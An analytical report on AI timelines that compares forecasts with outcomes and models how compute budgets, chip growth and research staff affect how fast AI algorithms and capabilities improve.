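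Yet respondents don't seem to read definitions very closely. The 2019 survey set a much lower bar than the others, since machines had to beat only the median worker and could fail at nearly a tenth of tasks. The 2022 survey required machines to outperform people at every task, but the date was 2060 in both. Many respondents may have had a date in mind for "human-level AI" and given it regardless of the definition.

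Readers can misread the questions as well. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the average member of the expert panel gave rapid AI progress by 2030 only a 23% chance. But according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, panelists had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events, which is a different quantity. For example, someone who thinks rapid progress is 40% likely, and that everyone will recognise it if it comes, should consider zero the most likely share. The organisers corrected the wording but said their main findings still stood.

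Forecasts differ even when surveys use the same definition. AI Digest used the 2023 survey's definition of machines that beat people at every task, and its median respondent said 2030, 17 years earlier than in the 2023 survey. AI Digest's respondents had volunteered, mostly through X and a newsletter about AI, and 73% had some professional or academic experience of the field. They also answered more than a year later, after a good deal of progress, so the gap reflects both differences of opinion and the later date.

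The expert panel allows a cleaner comparison because its members answer the same question in the same month. In its first results, published as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the spread came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. For example, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize for each. The least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

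Where people work partly explains why they disagree. In the 25 interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so more careful definitions would remove only some of the disagreement.

### Eighteen months, scored

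In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Todd joined the expert panel in August 2025, so for part of that period he had forecast the same things as the experts, the superforecasters and the public. For his earlier views he used an article he had published in March 2025, and for company leaders he used their past predictions.

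| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above every group's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in spring 2026 |
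| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | 2024 survey of researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts' forecasts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders' forecasts were slightly too fast. Todd suggests reading a leader's prediction of six months as six to eighteen. Applying the same correction to the one to four years that leaders gave for AGI in early 2026 would put its arrival between 2027 and 2038, but the correction was made for six-month predictions and may not hold over several years.

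Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he set his forecasts about halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. He also misread test scores. On the curve these scores follow, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can be low even when progress is rapid. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. Other forecasters can make the same corrections, so their next errors won't necessarily be in the same direction.

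Only five of Todd's formal forecasts could be scored. Three were within his stated range, and the other two predicted slower progress than occurred. He chose which forecasts to include and scored them himself. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. His median forecast for revenue may turn out too high.

Some forecasts of benchmark scores were close or too high. The AI Digest respondents forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about one programming test, at 88% against 81%, and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test, at 62% against 82%. They were furthest off on revenue, expecting $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, when the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected more public concern about AI than there was.

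Most of this group already held short timelines, but that outlook doesn't seem to explain its good scores. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, with the later group very slightly ahead.

### Predictions that came too early

Over a longer period, however, the best-known errors were forecasts that expected progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which is roughly a general agent by 1985.

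Disappointments like these led to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a reputation for promising too much. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says that academics afterwards became wary of predictions and preferred rigorous results. That caution may be one reason researchers surveyed since then have predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

People still overpromise about AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The other two were by Amodei and Sam Altman, the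 head of OpenAI.

This record looks much worse than the one Todd describes, but much of the difference comes from how predictions are scored. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. Those six months might matter to a finance minister planning a budget, but they would not matter to a safety researcher wondering whether there are three years left or thirty. The Ledger also picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

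Company leaders have a further reason to predict dates that are too early, because they are estimating how long their own work will take. People underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in 1979. In an experiment by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. People imagine the steps that lead to success and leave out what could go wrong, such as illness or faulty equipment.

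The same psychologists found that people don't underestimate how long *other* people's projects will take. That fits Todd's result that company leaders predicted dates a little too early and outsiders predicted dates too late, though the match doesn't prove a common cause.

The usual remedy is to set the plan aside and look at how long similar projects took. A student, for example, can ask last year's students how long their work took. Nobody has built a general agent, so the nearest comparisons are projects such as chess computers and self-driving cars. Musk has promised full autonomy for Teslas within about a year almost every year since 2015. Self-driving cars are a worrying comparison because impressive demonstrations came early, but learning to handle rare, difficult cases took years more. A software agent can fail thousands of times in testing without hurting anybody, so its developers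 should be able to work through rare cases faster.

### What a short record can show

Recent results count against some forecasts. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. If the usual gap between the task lengths AI can complete with 50% and 80% success still holds, the best models had already reached seven to ten hours at 80% by November. Forecasts that put a general agent far off because they assume slow progress in software should therefore be earlier.

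Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale among the panel's experts and 0.39 among its superforecasters, who had underestimated progress most. Such errors also predate the 18 months Todd discusses. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions three older benchmarks on which both groups had underestimated progress.

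Applying the same correction to the long forecasts would be a mistake. If the eight-hour mark came about six times as fast as the experts expected, dividing the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 by six would give 2030. But few of the experts can have reached 2050 by extending the time-horizon trend. Some people with late dates expect test scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores mean much. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A higher score on FrontierMath would be only weak evidence against his argument.

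The forecasts that have been settled are also a biased sample. Questions that resolve within 18 months need quick, objective answers, so most are about tests that a computer can mark, which is the kind of work agents do best. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about when AI will handle a difficult client or choose a good research direction. The misses also aren't independent. One period of fast progress raised scores in both mathematics and programming, so five low forecasts may reflect a single mistake.

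A year ago, forecasters were instead moving their estimates later. The Metaculus median moved two years later in the year to February 2026, and Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 in April 2025 to 2030 that November, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

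## How much do money and computing power shorten development?

Money speeds up AI development mainly by buying computing power, with diminishing returns. On one plausible assumption, a developer with ten times the computing power does research only about three times as fast. Leading developers have kept progress fast by increasing their computing power several-fold every year. The wait for a general agent therefore depends on how long they can sustain that growth, as well as on how many chips they have today.

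### Where the chips go

A leading developer uses its chips to train models, run experiments, serve customers and run AI agents for its own staff, and many of the chips can do any of these jobs. Anthropic's share prospectus describes "a single, fungible pool" of computing power, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. When customers need more computing power, the company has to get more chips or do less research.

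Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5, whose training probably used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for three to five months. Most of the remaining research and development spending paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last three months of the year.

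Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 12% of that spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, compared with just under 10% at OpenAI. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, so the final run's share of the actual computation is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending.

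The cost of a model's final training run is a poor guide to the total cost of developing it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was likely higher.

Running agents for staff is the newest use of chips and is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. That rate can't last long, because a use that took 1% of the company's chips would take 64% six months later. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company automating its research would use only 5–10% of its compute to run the AIs and 35% for their experiments.

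### Current budgets

Spending has risen several-fold since 2024. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with figures from Anthropic's prospectus.

| Developer and period | Spending on compute | Share not spent on paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About $6.8 billion | At least 62% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $17 billion | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | At least 73% |
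| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | – |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $50 billion (committed) | – |

Gan worked out Anthropic's shares from its accounts, which put an upper limit on what it spent on paying customers. The remainder includes free users and ordinary internal use as well as research and model development, so the research share could be lower than the table suggests. Press reports collected by Epoch AI imply that about 60% of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went on research and development, close to the figure from the accounts.

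OpenAI budgeted about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent far less in 2025, but its spending is growing faster. It spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based on the prospectus. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its 2026 total will be nearly $29 billion.

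Investors pay for part of this. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) cites press reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion in 2025. Anthropic earns more from customers than it spends on compute, but it still made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

It takes time to turn a new budget into chips. Anthropic gets most of its compute under contracts that it signs years ahead. When it needed more at short notice in the third quarter, it paid higher prices for $5 billion of short-term capacity. Some of the long-term contracts described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) run for twenty years. A week after that article, an amended prospectus put all purchase commitments and leases at $895 billion, with $69.8 billion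 due in the twelve months from September 30, 2026.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) concluded in August that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of compute. The supply of chips may slow it first. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute still goes to uses other than frontier AI, so the leading developers can increase their compute faster than the total grows for a while by taking a larger share. After that, they can keep up the pace only if the whole industry builds faster, and it already invests nearly $1 trillion a year.

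### Why ten times the chips isn't ten times the speed

Economists measure diminishing returns with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. If the elasticity of research speed to compute is ε, then

pace of research ∝ (research compute)^ε

With an elasticity of 1, ten times the compute would give ten times the pace. Gan assumes 0.5, which gives √10, or about 3.2 times the pace. An elasticity of 0.3 would only double the pace. The elasticity is probably below 1 because a company runs its most promising experiments first, so extra chips go to less promising ones. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, even when chips are available.

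Gan applies the formula to a scenario in which a developer takes 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and its stock of chips doubles every six months. A developer with half the research compute would take 22.1 months, a delay of about four months. If the stock of chips weren't growing, the delay would be seven and a half months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

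Under the same formula, doubling the research compute from the start would cut the 18 months to about 14, and multiplying it by ten would cut them to about 8.

Nobody has measured the elasticity well, and Gan's value of one half is only an assumption. The estimated loss from having half the compute varies fairly little, from about three months with an elasticity of 0.3 to five and a half months with an elasticity of 1. The benefit of a very large increase in compute depends much more on the true elasticity.

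### What happens if compute grows more slowly

A developer whose compute stops growing at the usual rate faces a different problem from one that has a smaller stock. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, three researchers ask what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. They start from two trends. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that OpenAI spent on research and development also grew at a steady exponential rate. They then link the trends with two equations. The first is

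*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. So the horizon depends only on effective compute, through some unknown function *F*. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is experiment compute, and λ sets how much it helps. A positive β means each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last. The equation omits researchers, whether human or AI, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that chips are what limits progress.

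Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This rate stays constant only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, so efficiency must grow λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If a company stopped adding chips, progress would gradually slow because each gain in efficiency makes the next one harder.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute. Putting everything together gives

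growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon to training compute. The 1 stands for the direct effect of bigger training runs, and λ/β for the better algorithms that come from more experiments. Because the horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, growth in the horizon will remain proportional to growth in compute.

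### Testing the model on two families of models

Researchers can test whether γ is constant by comparing AI models that use the same algorithms and differ only in training compute. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line. Repeating this with models that share a different set of algorithms should give a line with the same slope.

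Whitfill and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. The researchers inferred horizons from benchmark scores and also measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across the 30 data points. The largest models fell slightly below the line. But Meta had trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, whereas developers of the models in METR's trend probably used more text for bigger models. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

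The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, would multiply the horizon by 2.8, which is one and a half doublings. At the November 2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that is only about five months of progress.

Two families of models are weak support for a forecast reaching into the 2030s, and a straight line would also follow from other theories. Even after the correction, the line bends slightly downward at the top, which would make every slowdown cause a longer delay. When Whitfill and colleagues used a curve instead of a straight line, the delay in reaching 50% success on week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

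### The seven-year delay

Suppose compute has been doubling every six months. If its growth rate halves, it will double every twelve months instead. On this model, the horizon's doubling time also becomes twice as long.

The 5.6 doublings from a working week to a working year would then take 41 months instead of 20, if compute growth halved today.

If the slowdown came a year from now, the horizon would first double 3.3 times at the old rate. The remaining 2.3 doublings would take about 17 months, so the horizon would reach the target eight months late. For 80% success, which needs about two and a half more doublings, the delay would be 17 months. Harder targets are delayed more because more of their doublings come after the slowdown begins.

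Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast works the same way. It takes OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025, and assumes that the computation a dollar buys will keep growing at its rate since 2018. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

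Progress since then has made this forecast's starting point out of date. With a doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would have reached 40 hours around the start of 2028, but the best models reached it in November 2026. They can also do tasks of roughly seven to ten hours at 80% success, a little over four doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At the current rate, those doublings would take about 15 months, so AI would reach a working month in early 2028, about when OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow. At the old seven-month rate, it would get there in mid-2029.

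A seven-year delay in reaching month-long tasks is therefore no longer a good forecast, even if the equations are right. A slowdown in 2028 would mainly delay longer tasks and higher success rates, which a general agent may well need.

### Could software improve without more chips?

The most doubtful assumption is that researchers never limit progress. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until something like this begins.

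Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, with Whitfill among the co-authors, work out what it would take. With compute and staff fixed, progress speeds up by itself if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes further gains arrive more than 1% faster. Two effects contribute:

effect of past gains + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1

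The first effect is below 1 if ideas get harder to find, as they do in industries from farming to semiconductors. The 2025 equations leave out the second effect, which is the help that better AI gives to research, so in that model progress on a fixed stock of chips can only slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that software progress could keep accelerating by itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the gain was still too small in September 2026, but the calculation is rough and the gain per point has been rising.

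Up to 2025, OpenAI's compute and horizon grew at nearly the same rate, roughly 3.3-fold a year. If that relation still held, compute would have to grow about tenfold a year for the horizon to double every 3.6 months. Over the past year, OpenAI's compute budget has tripled and Anthropic's spending has grown 4.3-fold. Even if each dollar bought 30% more computation than a year earlier, that growth would imply a doubling every five or six months.

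Something else must explain the difference, and AI assistance is a natural candidate because METR assessed that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. But METR also changed its tasks, which made measured growth look faster, and companies may have moved chips from customers to research. The extra speed also doesn't show that AI could speed up development without new chips, because the companies were buying huge numbers of them at the same time.

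Compute still matters when the model includes researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI tools also doubled the effective amount of research labour every year, the slowdown in the same formula would be between a third and two-fifths. These estimates assume that labour can partly make up for missing compute, and researchers disagree about how far it can.

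The proportional rule probably exaggerates how much a slowdown would now delay development, and the error will grow if AI takes over more of the research. If AI passes the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, the rule will stop being useful.

### Good ideas and few chips

If better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips, a small team with an excellent idea might beat a rich one. One obstacle is that some algorithms are much better only at large scale.

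One estimate held that better algorithms made AI training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tested important innovations from that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. When they added other innovations from published research, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

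They then compared methods at different scales. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, pulled further ahead of an older design, the LSTM, as training compute increased. After accounting for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Many of the other innovations gave about the same proportional improvement at every scale.

An invented example shows why a small team has trouble finding and benefiting from methods that work best at large scale. Suppose a new method is only as efficient as the old one in a training run of 10^18 operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It is then 4 times as efficient as the old method at 10^20 operations and 128 times as efficient at 10^25. A team that can only afford runs of 10^20 would reject it in favour of a method that is 5 times as efficient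 at every scale. Even if the team chose the new method, it would get only a fourfold gain, while a richer competitor that read the team's paper and trained at 10^25 would get a 128-fold gain.

The finding also affects Whitfill and colleagues' model, which treats algorithmic efficiency as the same at every scale. Their two families of models had similar slopes, but both are transformers, so the test couldn't detect a change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers. If the next big idea also works best at large scale, slower growth in compute would reduce both the size of training runs and the benefit of better algorithms, and the delay would be longer than the model predicts.

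A team with few chips can still follow others cheaply. Denain and Wu point out that such a team can skip many experiments by reading about methods that already work or by training on a leading model's output. MiniMax spent only $141 million on research compute in a year, and Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The relatively large share of compute spending that MiniMax put into final training runs fits this explanation, though Z.ai's share doesn't. But a team building the first general agent would have no finished one to copy and would have to pay for the large experiments itself.

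## How much does a larger staff shorten development?

A developer that can't get more chips can still hire more people, but the larger staff will have to share the same chips. Under mid-range assumptions, ten times the staff would roughly double the pace of algorithmic progress. The evidence is weak, so the effect could be anything from no gain to a gain of more than fourfold.

### Why people and months aren't interchangeable

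Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. When the work fell behind schedule, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he generalized the experience into what he called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Brooks gives the example of a job that should take three programmers four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain and the deadline is two months away, so the manager adds two people. One of the original programmers spends the third month training them, which leaves only two people doing the planned work. The team of five then needs another 1.4 months to finish the remaining seven person-months. The original three would have finished at the end of the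 fifth month, so adding two people seems to save about two and a half weeks. Brooks argues that dividing the work again and testing the extra pieces would take up that time too.

On a project that lasts several years, a recruit who takes up a month of a colleague's time in training can make up for it over the next two years. But adding people also increases the number of pairs who may need to coordinate. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Some work also has to happen in order. If a training run lasts four months and the next decision depends on its result, hiring won't bring that decision forward.

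Researchers can also duplicate each other's work, as when two groups find the same improvement in the same month. Economists call this "stepping on toes", a term also used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The combined loss from working in parallel is called the parallelisation penalty. Economists usually write it as an exponent, λ, so that multiplying the staff by *N* multiplies their output by *N*^λ. There is no penalty if λ is 1, but if λ is 0.5, a hundred times the staff produces only ten times as much.

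### What open-source projects show

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) measured how team size affected output per person in 201 open-source projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. Most such projects have very small teams, so the researchers sampled each size range separately. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the team size cut output per person by 22–30%.

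Total output therefore rose by 40–56% with each doubling of staff, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6. Ten times as many people would get three to four times as much done.

This probably overstates the penalty for a company. The researchers counted everyone who contributed code within a 42-week period as a team member. A famous project attracts many people who fix one fault and leave, and they lower the average without slowing anybody down.

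The choice of measure also makes a large difference. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with four tools for extracting the data, and output per person fell as teams grew every time. With one of the tools, the results imply that doubling a team cuts saved changes per person by about 27%, but cuts "Halstead effort" per person, an estimate of programming work based on the code's length and vocabulary, by about 57%. A fall of more than half would mean that the larger team got less done in total. These figures don't adjust for how the teams collaborate, and neither is a good measure of the value of a research idea.

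### The research production function

AI research needs chips as well as people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe it with a production function, an equation that links what goes into research to what comes out:

rate of algorithmic improvement = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

*A* is the efficiency of today's algorithms, and θ is a constant that converts research effort into progress. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find. *K* is experiment compute, and *L* is research labour, which now includes AI agents as well as people. *F* combines *K* and *L* into one measure of research effort, and λ is the parallelisation penalty. The earlier equation for a slowdown in compute has the same form, but uses experiment compute alone in place of *F*.

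The value of extra staff depends mainly on *F*. Whitfill and Wu use a standard form from economics:

*F* = [*s* · *K*^ρ + (1 − *s*) · *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *s* is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can replace chips. If σ is above 1, researchers can replace chips fairly well, perhaps by designing experiments carefully enough to need fewer of them. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps the pace, however many people the company hires. If σ is zero, *F* depends only on whichever input is scarcer. For example, a firm with ten taxis gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift.

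### Two answers from 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee. If companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee that follows a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

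Compute became far cheaper over the decade, and compute per employee rose by a larger proportion than the price fell. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so chips and researchers looked like good substitutes.

But researchers may have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Progress would then depend on how many experiments of that size the company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a leading training run. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute this way, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

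Both estimates are based on the same spending. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute rather than staff. Because each unit of computation was getting cheaper, they seemed to be replacing staff with compute. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, even relative to wages. Companies spent a larger share on experiments despite the rising price, which suggests that they couldn't easily use more staff instead.

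Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The version based on raw compute uses better data. But if that version were correct, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

The data are too coarse to decide the matter. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute they had used for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second estimate depends on. Epoch AI's later figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute in 2024 as on final training runs. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the estimates, but a ratio that drifted over the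 decade could invalidate them.

The staff numbers include people in sales and operations, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Calculating the price of compute in another way lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. This matters in theory because any value below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace of development. But if chips and staff had equal weight, the ceiling would be about 300 times the current pace, which is too high to affect any company.

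Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Ten times the staff

The table shows how much faster a company's algorithms would improve if it hired ten times as many researchers of the same quality and kept the same chips. Chips and staff start with equal weight, so a 1% increase in either raises research effort by 0.5%. The table includes an elasticity of 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from an Epoch AI model of automation.

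| Elasticity of substitution | No penalty | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 2.9 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.61 | 2.1 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

With an elasticity of 0.61 and no penalty, even an unlimited staff would only triple the pace.

Equal weights may also overstate the effect of staff. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 computer-vision models and concluded that research of this kind would depend on equipment about five times as much as American science and engineering research in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies spend sensibly, each input's share of the cost reflects its weight. With a weight of one third and an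 elasticity of 1, ten times the staff would raise the pace 2.2 times without a penalty, and 1.5 times with a λ of 0.5.

The effect on the whole schedule is smaller, because bigger training runs also contribute to progress. If they supply half of the growth in effective compute and four years of work remain, algorithms that improve 1.8 times as fast would cut the remaining time to just under three years. At 4.6 times, the most favourable figure in the table, the work would take 17 months.

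### The slow corporation

Nobody can multiply a company's staff by ten as an experiment, so Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project imagined the reverse in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They start with NormalCorp, a hypothetical company that resembles a future leading AI company and has 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million Nvidia H100 chips, and a year to work.

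Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company, SlowCorp, that has only a week to work and 800 researchers, none better than the median at a leading company today. Its 500 million chips let it do as much computation in that week as NormalCorp, a second imagined company, does in a year. They guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less.

They then imagine AutomatedCorp, which has 200,000 researchers as good as the world's best, 50 years, and just enough chips to do the same total computation. It represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks at least as big as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect it to bring at least ten times the progress, and more likely twenty. Anyone who thinks that slow researchers would greatly hold back a company, but that fast ones would hardly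 help, has to explain why today's companies are right at the point where extra labour stops being useful.

One possible explanation is that chips and researchers are poor substitutes for each other and that companies have already balanced them. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of wheat, which needs land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times as much water adds little. To test how much this matters, the table compares the three companies' total research effort, calculated from the production function with equal weights at NormalCorp, no parallelisation penalty and no differences in quality.

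| Elasticity of substitution | SlowCorp, relative to NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp, relative to NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | One third | About 800 times |
| 1 | One sixteenth | 50 times |
| 0.61 | 1/88 | 3 times |
| 0 | 1/250 | The same |

The worse SlowCorp does, the less AutomatedCorp gains. So if NormalCorp is in balance, the intuition that SlowCorp would get very little done is a reason to expect less from extra labour, which weakens the argument.

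Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that companies have balanced research labor and compute. They point out that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so there can't be just one narrow range in which both inputs are useful. Also, no wage would get companies researchers who work much faster, so they have had no chance to balance researchers' speed against chips.

In the forum discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), one reader objected that the leading training runs had grown too, so the number of near-frontier experiments might have hardly changed and companies might never have left the narrow range. Another participant answered that a company could aim for a smaller training run and do many experiments near that size. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this same point, and the thought experiment can't settle it.

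The AutomatedCorp comparison gives little support for hiring. Greenblatt and Lifland assume a parallelisation penalty, with a λ of about 0.7 for the step from 800 researchers to 4,000 and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. In that second step, having fifty times as many researchers helps only about as much as having researchers who work three times as fast. Nearly all of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from its researchers working fifty times as fast, which a company can't achieve by recruiting people.

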